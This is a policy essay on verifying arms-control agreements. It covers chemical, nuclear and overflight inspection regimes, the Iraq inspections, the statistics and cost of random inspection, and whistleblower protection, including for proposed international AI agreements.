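Most inspections take place at sites the host country has declared. According to India's National Authority for the CWC, inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice before a routine visit to a plant that handles the most tightly controlled chemicals. By June 2014, the American Chemical Society (ACS) reports, the OPCW had visited just over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. The OPCW has approved 210 industry inspections for 2026. If there are still about 5,000 sites, visiting each one once at that rate would take about 24 years. Inspectors return to the most dangerous plants more often, so reaching all the others takes longer.

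The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, can sometimes visit places other than those where a state keeps declared nuclear material. In 2018 it made 183 of these visits, called complementary access, with 24 hours' notice or in some cases two hours', World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. They were about 6% of its 3,011 verifications that year.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each country 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads so that only their number was visible. This was a good way to check how many warheads a missile carried, but it gave neither side a right to look for missiles elsewhere.

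The two countries carried out 328 of these inspections before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, and President Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty the following February. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not include inspections. The treaty expired without a successor on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the inspections stopped, and President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension.

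The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would let inspectors search a whole region for signs of an underground explosion. According to FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, a commentary on the treaty's inspection rules, the area must be continuous, no larger than 1,000 square kilometres (the size of a circle about 36 kilometres across) and no more than 50 kilometres across. Up to 40 inspectors could work there for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 days, and the team could grow if it had to drill. The search area has to be large because seismometers give only the approximate location of an explosion.

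An on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would be much harder to start than a chemical weapons inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to vote for it, so 22 members could block it by opposing it or abstaining. Even after approval, the inspected state would have the final say on any access, according to FAS. No state has this right of inspection yet, because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

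### Iraq, 1991–2003

Iraq came closer than any other country to unlimited inspection. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. In August 1991 the Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any place, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see. The inspectors flew over the country in helicopters, had the use of an American U-2 spy plane, took away documents and left cameras running in factories. Iraq accepted these terms because it had lost a war and wanted the Council to lift economic sanctions.

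Iraq resisted inspections from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to drive off inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. In September Iraq held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors kept their evidence both times. Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors had regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, without discovering the weapons programme, although some of the secret work took place in other buildings at the site.

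The biological programme was harder to expose. UNSCOM inspectors first visited its main production plant, al-Hakam, in 1991. Iraqi officials said the plant made animal feed, which was hard to disprove because much the same equipment can grow harmless or dangerous microbes. The best evidence eventually came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraqi officials could not account for much of it.

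In July 1995, more than four years after the inspections began, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also loaded these agents into bombs and missile warheads. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of the al-Hakam plant in 1996. The right to enter the plant had not been enough, because the inspectors also needed to know what Iraq had bought and to hear from someone inside the programme.

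The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. A successor commission returned in November 2002 with the right to enter even presidential palaces without notice. In less than four months it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003.

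The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no such stockpiles either, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its stocks in 1991. Iraq had done so largely in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove this when it later told the truth. The inspectors had about the best access possible in 2003 and their findings were broadly right, but they could not prove that nothing was hidden, which was the standard the American government applied.

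### The Open Skies Treaty

States can observe a country from the air without entering its buildings. The *Treaty on Open Skies*, which North American and European states signed in 1992, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory. It came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

Each member has a quota of flights that it must accept every year. The first quotas were 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together, while large European countries such as Germany had 12. Two states may fly over each other the same number of times, and no state can conduct more flights in a year than it must accept. A country also cannot use more than half of another's quota, so the United States could conduct at most 21 of the 42 flights over Russia and Belarus.

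The observing country gives 72 hours' notice of its arrival and presents its route after it lands. The host can send its own people on the flight and can ask for route changes for flight safety, but not to hide a military base. This limit on the host makes the right of overflight much stronger than most inspection rights on the ground.

The *Treaty on Open Skies* limits the sensors that observation aircraft may carry. Ordinary cameras and video may have a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared and three metres for radar, which works at night and through cloud. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members, and crews must cover the sensors on the way to and from the observation area. The treaty also bans equipment for intercepting radio signals.

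Any member can buy a copy of the images from any flight. A small country without satellites could therefore see the same photographs of a Russian base that the Pentagon saw. The images went to governments rather than the public, but few arms control arrangements have come closer to the open evidence a universal agreement would require.

The treaty lost its two largest members as relations between them worsened. The United States complained that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and it withdrew in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members, many of them American allies, to guarantee that they would not pass images to the United States. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left in December 2021. The treaty remains in force among the others, most of which are European states with little reason to fear one another.

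Commercial satellites now sell pictures about as sharp as the treaty allows, so the loss is smaller than it would have been in 1992. Aircraft can still fly below cloud, and an image is harder to dispute when both sides watched the crew take it. But neither aircraft nor satellites can photograph the inside of a building, where most biological and computing work happens.

### What random inspections can find

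No inspectorate can visit everything, so it has to choose, and one way is to pick sites at random. Suppose a state has listed N sites, D of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit n at random and never miss a violation at a site they visit. Their chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When D is small, this is very close to 1 − (1 − n/N)^D.

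If 5 of 1,000 listed sites are in violation and inspectors visit 100, each offending site has a 90% chance of escaping a visit. The chance that all five escape is about 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the inspectors have a 41% chance of finding at least one. They would need about 370 inspections to raise that to 90%. If only one site is in violation, 100 inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it, and the inspectors would need 900 for a 90% chance.

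If the inspectors visit a new random sample of 100 sites every year and the violations continue, they have a 93% chance of finding at least one within five years. That may be soon enough to catch the construction of a large factory, but not a programme that needs only eight months.

The inspectors must also recognise what they see, as the years of visits to al-Hakam show. If they notice a violation only half the time, their chance of finding one in 100 visits falls from 41% to about 23%, and they need roughly 740 visits instead of 370 to reach 90%. Better training could therefore improve detection more than hundreds of extra visits would.

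All of this assumes that the violations are at listed sites, but a government that plans to cheat can leave a site off the list. If all five violations are at unlisted sites, the inspectors could visit all 1,000 listed sites and still find nothing. If the inspectors thought there was a 20% chance that all five were at listed sites, they would have only about an 8% chance of finding any of them with 100 visits.

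Inspectors have long known about this problem. In *On-site Inspections and Verification* (1999), a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the former IAEA official Rich Hooper compared traditional nuclear inspections to a financial audit. Auditors can confirm that the accounts a firm shows them are correct but may never hear about a second set of books. The IAEA's findings reflect the same limit. For 2023, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 74 states, but for another 107 it could say this only about declared material.

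A recent example is Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its programme. The OPCW then spent years questioning whether the declaration was complete. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors far more help. The OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 further locations may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025, collected 19 samples and interviewed experts from the old programme, and the new authorities had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. Not all of these locations will turn out to be weapons sites, but random visits to declared sites would not have led inspectors to them.

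A universal right of entry means inspectors are no longer limited to a list of sites, but it makes random inspection nearly useless. If a country has a million non-private buildings and five of them hide weapons work, 100 random visits have about a 0.05% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would need roughly 369,000 visits for a 90% chance.

The universal right of entry lets inspectors follow up any lead. Suppose satellite images, customs records and a complaint from an employee point to 200 buildings, one of which contains the violation. With 100 visits, the inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it, a thousand times higher than before. Under an ordinary treaty, inspectors with the same leads might be refused entry because the building was not on the list. The violator also has to worry that any supplier or electricity bill could lead inspectors to the building, since they can enter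 buildings of every kind.

A clean inspection proves little about the country as a whole. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then ran the IAEA, wrote in the UNIDIR collection that an inspection can only confirm that nothing irregular seems to be happening "at a particular location at a particular point in time". A universal right of entry gives inspectors more locations to choose from, but they can still miss a violation by visiting the wrong site or arriving on the wrong day.

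### The size of a universal inspectorate

The two existing inspectorates have tiny budgets by military standards. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, and the OPCW's budget decision (2025) allots €33.2 million to verification in the same year. The total, about €205 million, is roughly the price of two or three modern fighter jets.

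The most detailed recent figures on the IAEA's inspection work are for 2023. According to the IAEA, its 848 safeguards staff carried out 3,136 verifications at 1,367 sites that year and spent 14,302 days in the field. The work cost €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million in extra contributions, or about €61,000 per verification. The staff carried out fewer than four verifications per employee. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at 350, so most of the staff do other work, such as analysing samples, maintaining equipment and studying satellite images.

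The OPCW's inspections appear to cost more. Dividing its 2026 verification budget by its 210 industry inspections gives about €158,000 each. This is an upper bound on the average cost of a visit, because the budget also pays for other verification work.

It is harder to estimate how many inspections a universal agreement would need. One benchmark is Iraq in 2002–2003, where the UN commission carried out 731 inspections in less than four months, a rate of about 2,400 a year in a country of around 25 million people. Inspecting the whole world at the same rate per person would take nearly 800,000 inspections a year. At €61,000–158,000 each, these would cost about €50–125 billion and, at the IAEA's ratio of staff to verifications, require more than 200,000 employees. A smaller inspectorate that carried out 100,000 inspections a year would cost €6–16 billion and need about 27,000 people.

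The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated the world's military spending in 2024 at more than $2.7 trillion. The Iraq-style inspectorate would cost roughly 2–5% of that, and the smaller one well under 1%. Either would pay for itself if it prevented even a modest arms race.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction. IAEA inspectors mostly return to plants they know, where they have already installed cameras and seals. An unfamiliar factory would take longer to inspect, but many visits to ordinary workplaces would take an afternoon. The estimates also leave out what hosts would spend on escorts and lose to interrupted production. Recruiting enough suitable inspectors might be harder than funding them, because people who can recognise a disguised weapons laboratory could usually earn more by working in a legitimate laboratory.

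Governments are reluctant to pay even for the inspectorates they have. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW recalled that 241 industry inspections a year were normal before the pandemic and asked for a return to that number in 2027. The OPCW has approved this, but it also had to call on 32 members to pay overdue contributions. At the IAEA, where demand for inspections is growing, member states refused to raise the 2026 budget even in line with inflation.

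A universal inspectorate could manage with far fewer visits if it followed good leads instead of choosing buildings at random. Its size would therefore depend heavily on how much employees, journalists and independent analysts were willing and able to tell it.

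## The right to publish: whistleblowers, citizens and outside analysts

An employee who knows which building holds the violation can save an inspectorate thousands of visits. In what specialists call societal verification, citizens, employees, journalists or independent analysts detect violations. If these people are free to publish, everyone who works in a weapons programme, supplies it or can buy a satellite image of it becomes a possible observer, and no government can suppress what they find. Freedom to publish also makes secret work riskier to organise, because each new recruit might talk. Managers have to keep the team small or spy on their staff, and either is likely to slow the work.

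American scientists visited Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona about once a year for much of the 1960s. The Israeli government controlled the visits tightly, and the visitors never found the underground plant that separated plutonium for bombs. American officials still concluded by the end of the decade that Israel probably had nuclear weapons or could soon build them, and President Nixon chose not to make an issue of it. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, later photographed the underground plant. The *Sunday Times* of London published his account in October 1986, after a nuclear physicist had questioned him at length. Experts estimated from his production figures that Israel could have built 100 to 200 warheads, several times as many as most outsiders had assumed.

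By the time the story appeared, Israeli agents had lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. The public had learned more from Vanunu than from years of official visits, but no government acted on what he revealed. Israel gave up no weapons and has never officially admitted to having any.

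### A duty to tell

Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, credits the idea to Lewis Bohn, who wrote about it in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and to Seymour Melman, who edited a 1958 book on inspection. Bohn wanted every government in an arms control agreement to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to hide a violation from the international inspectors. He also thought governments should have to publicize these laws to their citizens, and that failing to do so should count as a major violation.

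In his 1961 work of fiction *The Voice of the Dolphins*, Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, suggested that an informer should receive a million dollars, tax-free. The accused government would pay, and would get the money back if the information turned out to be wrong. However, a government caught building bombs might not pay on time. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included the duty to report, the rewards and the offer of asylum in the treaty language described earlier.

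Interest in citizen reporting faded in the 1960s along with the hope of general disarmament. Joseph Rotblat, who had resigned from the American atomic bomb project in 1944, revived the idea after the Cold War for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He reasoned that technical checks that catch 90–95% of violations are good enough for most weapons but not for a world without nuclear weapons, where a few hidden bombs would give their owner enormous power. Citizens could report some of the violations that technical checks miss. If technical checks miss one violation in ten and citizens independently miss three in ten, only three in a hundred escape both. The two kinds of failure are unlikely to be fully independent, since a state that is good at hiding buildings is often also good at scaring citizens out of reporting them.

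Rotblat's evidence that people would report their own governments was a 1958 opinion poll. In all six countries surveyed, a clear majority thought citizens should have a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half said they would do so themselves. Overall, 84% of scientists and engineers said they would report them, compared with 69% of everyone else. But scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the samples, all six countries were democracies, and respondents risked nothing by telling a pollster they would inform on their government.

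Rotblat also wanted scientists to keep a register of colleagues with weapons skills and notice when any of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. Watching for such changes can reveal a secret weapons programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. But a register that tracks where every nuclear physicist works is also a surveillance system, and Rotblat's assurance that it need not look like spying on colleagues is not very convincing.

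Later proposals kept the protections for whistleblowers and added technology. A model treaty banning nuclear weapons would give people who report violations the right to asylum, according to Transcend's *Protecting Whistleblowers*. Bansak (2012) quotes Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior American arms control official, who imagined citizens helping to detect violations with sensors in their mobile phones.

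### How long a secret can last

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on leaks in order to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each of N insiders has a small chance p of exposing the secret in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody does so in a given year is (1 − p)^N. He treats the chance that somebody does as a constant yearly rate, so the probability of exposure by year t is

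L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

With 5,000 insiders over ten years, this comes to about 18% if p is 0.000004 and about 84% if p is ten times higher. The result therefore depends heavily on p, which nobody can observe directly.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders, which gives a p of about four in a million. He got nearly the same figure from the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis for 25 years. The third scandal, over unsound forensic work at the FBI, involved about 500 people and lasted six years. It gives a p of about 245 in a million, sixty times as high.

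Grimes deliberately overcounted insiders to keep p low. If only one NSA employee in ten knew about PRISM, p would be ten times higher, enough to raise the figure in the example from 18% to 84%. He acknowledges that he could use only secrets that had come out, which pushes p up, but he thinks his high head counts more than make up for this. Nobody can check this because the best-kept secrets are missing from the data.

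Tuskegee is also a strange example of a secret, because the doctors published their results in medical journals for decades. In the FBI case, the chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal broke, and they ignored him. The model assumes that one leak is enough, but in both cases the information was available for years before anyone with influence paid attention.

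In *Reader Comments* on the journal's website, two readers, mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016), also criticised the equations and input values. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, then conceded that the original formula holds only when the number of insiders stays constant, as it does in the example above. Even then, the formula uses a yearly probability as if it were a yearly rate, so it gives a secret shared by everyone on Earth only a 63% chance of coming out in the first year. The error is small for programmes of a few thousand people.

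A more serious weakness is that the model is memoryless, as Grimes explains in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. In the model, an insider is as likely to talk in the first year as in the tenth. Real people tend to talk when something changes, for example when they retire, lose faith in the cause or see the government that frightened them begin to collapse.

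### Secrets that lasted

Several very large programmes stayed hidden longer than the model predicts. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, near the end of the Second World War, but the public learned what they had achieved only in the 1970s. Grimes's lowest p gives a 68% chance of exposure over 29 years, so the codebreakers were somewhat lucky. His highest p gives a 94% chance within three years, which is hard to believe of people who were proud of their work and sworn to secrecy.

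The American atomic bomb project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. The American public learned of it when the United States bombed Hiroshima, but spies at Los Alamos had been informing the Soviet government for some time. Because the insiders who were willing to talk went to a foreign government instead of a newspaper, they warned one rival and no one else.

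The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme in the early 1970s, just as it was joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first of its senior scientists to defect, did so in 1989, and the British and American governments raised the matter privately with Moscow instead of publishing what he had told them. A right to publish would have made little difference in the sixteen years before he defected, because the people who knew about the programme could not have exercised that right, but it might have made the programme public sooner after his defection.

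Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, worked at the Moscow institute that developed the nerve agents now known as Novichok. His job was to keep foreign spies from detecting the work, so he knew a great deal about it. He published a first article in a Moscow newspaper in 1991, and hardly anyone noticed. A second, written with the chemist Lev Fedorov, appeared in September 1992, while Russia and other countries were completing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov the next month for revealing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994, partly because the rules he had supposedly broken were secret.

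Mirzayanov fared much better than Vanunu, probably because he spoke out just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Russian journalists could defend him and foreign scientists could campaign for him. Other governments still did very little. Russia never declared the Novichok agents, and the convention's members did not add them to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. Mirzayanov also published chemical structures of the agents in a 2008 book. A universal agreement would need to specify whether its freedom to publish covers information that could help someone make a weapon.

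### What outsiders can see from above

Independent analysts can detect a violation without inside knowledge if it is large and outdoors. In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, reported that commercial satellite images showed about 120 apparent missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen in western China. The sites lay about three kilometres apart in a regular grid, and inflatable domes like those at a known Chinese missile training site covered many of them. A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, with room for about 110 silos, and another analyst soon identified a third. For decades China had operated only about 20 silos for its intercontinental missiles.

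US Strategic Command responded that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. American intelligence had presumably known about the silos, but now anyone could buy the images and check the claim, including people in countries that distrust the Pentagon. The Chinese government neither confirmed nor explained the construction. The images could not show whether the silos held missiles, and American politicians used them to argue for a larger arsenal. Accurate information can frighten a rival as much as reassure it. The silo discoveries are therefore a reason to doubt the widespread impression, described in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (Al-Sayed, 2022), that more transparency would almost surely make the world safe from nuclear danger.

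Analysts depend on a few companies, and the companies depend on governments that license them and buy most of their pictures. American licences let the government restrict what a company photographs or sells on national security grounds. The government can also buy exclusive rights to images, as it did in 2001 with one company's sharp images of Afghanistan. For more than two decades, American rules kept companies from selling detailed pictures of Israel, including Dimona, until regulators relaxed the limit in 2020. In March 2025, the American government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to a service that supplied commercial satellite images. A universal inspection agreement would therefore have to protect the right to buy and share images as well as the right to publish conclusions.

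### Whistleblowers in AI agreements

Satellites cannot show which model the chips in a data centre are training, so people who design AI agreements have returned to Bohn's idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban large training runs and much AI research. Its whistleblower clause covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as relatives who are at risk because of a disclosure. Parties could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten them, and would have to offer them asylum and safe passage. Contracts that forbid them to speak would be void. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty, and Scher and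 colleagues note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protection.

The draft treaty protects people who take information to the coalition or to a member government, but has no comparable protection for those who go to a newspaper. It also forbids members to publish prohibited research, so a whistleblower who posted a secret training method online to prove that it existed could break the treaty.

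American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and the researchers' home governments could supervise the interviews. The supervision is meant to prevent misconduct, but it could also silence witnesses, a problem shared by interviews under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and think that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work, so interviewing all of them would be feasible.

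*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way that an employee might talk safely when her own government is watching her. Her company would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building guarded by the foreign verifier, because encrypted messages would not protect her if someone had tampered with her computer or put a camera behind her desk. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody stood out by staying to talk. The employee could read what her company had declared about her own project, on a computer whose screen neither side's representative could see, and then say whether it was true. She could expose a violation she hadn't known about, for example by noticing that the declaration left out half her team.

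Those conversations would be confidential and limited to agreed subjects. This protects trade secrets and makes the arrangement easier for governments to accept, but it leaves the verifying government free to keep quiet about what it learns. An agreement could combine the two approaches by using confidential interviews to gather evidence and letting the employee publish if nobody acted within, say, 90 days.

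Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates both as likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective they would be, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. The more cautious judgment seems right, since nobody has tried such a programme against a determined government.

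Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose a covert project needs 300 people for one year. Grimes's formula roughly puts the chance of a leak at 0.1% with the lowest of his estimates of each insider's chance of exposing a secret, and at 7% with the highest. For an even chance of exposure within the year, each insider would need roughly a 0.4% chance of exposing the project, about sixteen times the highest estimate. Legal protection, asylum and regular private interviews might raise the chance that much, but existing cases don't prove that they would. Construction workers and chip suppliers would add more potential witnesses. But as AI systems take over more of the research, a covert project will need fewer people who could have second thoughts.

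### What protects AI whistleblowers now

Existing law protects some AI employees, mostly when they report to the authorities. The EU's AI Act extends the general EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. Those rules also protect people who go to the press in some cases, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects employees of large AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, provided they report to the authorities or to someone responsible inside the company. It gives less protection to employees with other jobs and to anyone who talks to a journalist.

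Private contracts can silence people too. In 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story came out.

The largest gap in whistleblower protection is for people who know about a state's covert programmes, which arms control inspectors most need to find. The EU's whistleblower rules leave the protection of classified information to national law, and its AI Act does not apply to military systems. Under the US Espionage Act, people who leak defence secrets cannot be acquitted on the grounds that publication served the public interest. An engineer in China who described a classified project to foreign inspectors could be prosecuted for spying.

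### False reports and planted evidence

In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, Rafid al-Janabi, asked for asylum in Germany and told German intelligence officers that he had helped build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The American government, which gave him the code name Curveball, used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. In 2011 he admitted that he had made it up. An offer of asylum protects honest witnesses but also gives other people a reason to lie.

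Publication and inspection can each help expose lies. In February 2003 UN inspectors went to a site Curveball had described and found a wall blocking the route his trucks would have had to take. The next month the IAEA announced that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, as its experts had established soon after receiving copies. Neither discovery stopped the war. Both claims had lasted so long partly because intelligence agencies kept the evidence to themselves.

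A state could also flood the system with hoaxes to discredit it, as Rotblat feared. He would have ignored anonymous reports, investigated every informant and perhaps punished deliberate lies. Ignoring anonymous reports seems a mistake, because it excludes the witnesses who have the most to fear. The newer AI proposals allow anonymity, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only for claims that someone has independently confirmed.

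If an inspectorate received 10,000 reports a year, 20 of them true, and its first review let through 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, it would have to follow up 517 reports, of which 18 would be true. Inspecting all 517 sites would cost €32–82 million at the €61,000–158,000 per inspection estimated earlier. That is well under half of what the two existing inspectorates spend on verification, so false reports would be affordable. The greater harm would be to the 499 wrongly accused sites and their governments, especially if the accusers had already published. To limit this harm, the inspectorate could publish findings that clear a site as prominently as the original accusation.

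Honest witnesses can also look like frauds. A week before the *Sunday Times* story, a rival British newspaper ridiculed Vanunu's claims as a possible hoax. His photographs and the long technical questioning made his account credible, and an informant who cannot bring out a photograph would find it harder to be believed.

### Can a treaty guarantee free speech?

More than 170 states, including North Korea, have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty that protects freedom of expression. But the covenant also permits restrictions for national security, the reason a government would give for silencing a weapons scientist. A universal inspection agreement would need a narrower and firmer promise that no state may punish anyone for reporting or publishing evidence of a violation.

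The Aarhus Convention, a European treaty on environmental information, contains such a promise. Its members may not penalise or harass people for using their rights under it, and since 2022 a special rapporteur has taken complaints from people under threat. When Belarus shut down an environmental group that had used the convention, the other members suspended some of its privileges, and Belarus withdrew in 2022. A treaty can evidently oblige states to protect free speech, but the states most likely to break that obligation may choose to withdraw.

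Parts of the promise are easy to verify. Inspectors can read a country's laws, check whether its newspapers and broadcasters carry the announcements Bohn wanted, and ask to meet a scientist who has disappeared from work. With the host's consent, they could stage a mock violation and count how many employees report it. Fear is much harder to measure. In 1996 Hussein Kamel, the defector who had helped expose Iraq's weapons programmes, went home after being promised a pardon and was dead within days. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews, but the inspectors never used it.

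Rotblat thought a dictatorship would have to either stay out of the treaty and face sanctions as a suspected violator, or join and let the inspectorate open offices where citizens could report violations. He added that a handful of genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. But secret police can watch those offices, and even a handful of reports is unlikely if the first person to make one disappears.

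The absence of leaks is therefore stronger evidence in some countries than in others. If a secret programme would have a 50% chance of leaking within a year, a year without leaks lowers a 40% suspicion to 25%, as the clean inspection did in the earlier example. If fear cuts the chance of a leak to 2%, the suspicion barely falls. An open society can reassure others in this way even when it publishes nothing about its weapons, but a closed one has to find another way. Rotblat accepted that inspectors would have to be much more vigilant in undemocratic countries, whose governments would probably call that discrimination.

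## What stays private, and how secrets are protected during inspection

The exemption for private life limits inspectors but also helps them, because an engineer who wants to report a violation needs somewhere to talk without her government listening. Violators can use the same privacy to hide their work, though how much they can hide depends on the weapon. Someone could grow bacteria in a spare bedroom but could not enrich uranium there.

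### A home, a laboratory, a base and a computer

A universal right of entry would not cover the inside of ordinary homes. In January 2003, UN inspectors with broader powers searched the Baghdad home of the physicist Faleh Hassan and found about 3,000 pages of documents, many of them on using lasers to enrich uranium. Another Iraqi scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, buried centrifuge parts and blueprints in his garden after the Gulf War of 1991, and nobody found them until he led American officials to them in 2003. A universal agreement would have barred inspectors from both homes, but the loss would have been modest. The IAEA said that Hassan's papers mostly concerned work it already knew about. Obeidi's parts would have mattered only if Iraq had restarted its programme, and running a nuclear weapons programme in a home is much harder than storing parts and documents there.

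Governments can also stretch the definition of a home. Iraq claimed special treatment for eight "presidential sites" that contained more than 1,000 buildings between them. An agreement could exempt only buildings that people live in, and let a judge authorise a search when there was specific evidence against a particular house. In a dictatorship, the judge would take orders from the government under suspicion, so an international panel would have to decide instead.

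In a company laboratory, inspectors could read the notebooks, take samples and check what the firm had bought. Personal privacy would protect the firm's employees and the patients in its drug trials, but not the firm itself, so a violator could hide evidence of forbidden experiments among medical records. It could also claim that a locked room contains a valuable industrial process. Inspectors would find this claim hard to reject because it is often true, and a competitor's chemist can learn a lot from a temperature gauge or the label on a drum. If the agreement ignored trade secrets, companies would have less reason to invest in research, but if it exempted them, most laboratories could keep inspectors out of the rooms they most need to see.

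On a military base, the exemption would cover the soldiers' living quarters, letters and medical files. Everything else would be open, including radio codes and war plans unrelated to banned weapons. A violating government could store small components in family housing, which can be the size of a town on a large base. More probably, it would demand a general exemption for military secrets, which would cover most places where a state would build weapons.

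Personal computers are the hardest case because the same drive can hold family photographs, the genetic sequence of a virus and the stolen weights of an AI model. Letting inspectors open any machine would allow them to read everyone's letters, but limiting them to office machines would let a manager evade inspection by telling staff to work on their own laptops. One option would be to require people to do regulated work only on registered machines at declared sites. Inspectors still could not search a private laptop, but keeping regulated work on it would be a violation, and a colleague who saw the file could report it without judging whether the science was dangerous.

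### Inspection under American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm who had refused to let a safety inspector into his working areas without a warrant. A company laboratory is therefore partly private under American law.

Congress had to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention in a way that complied with this rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government must first ask a site's owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner taking part in the hearing.

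For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which doesn't require suspicion of wrongdoing. To get one, the government must show that the site falls under the convention's reporting rules and that the OPCW chose it properly. For most kinds of industrial plant, it must also show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. Plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals share a national limit of 20 inspections a year.

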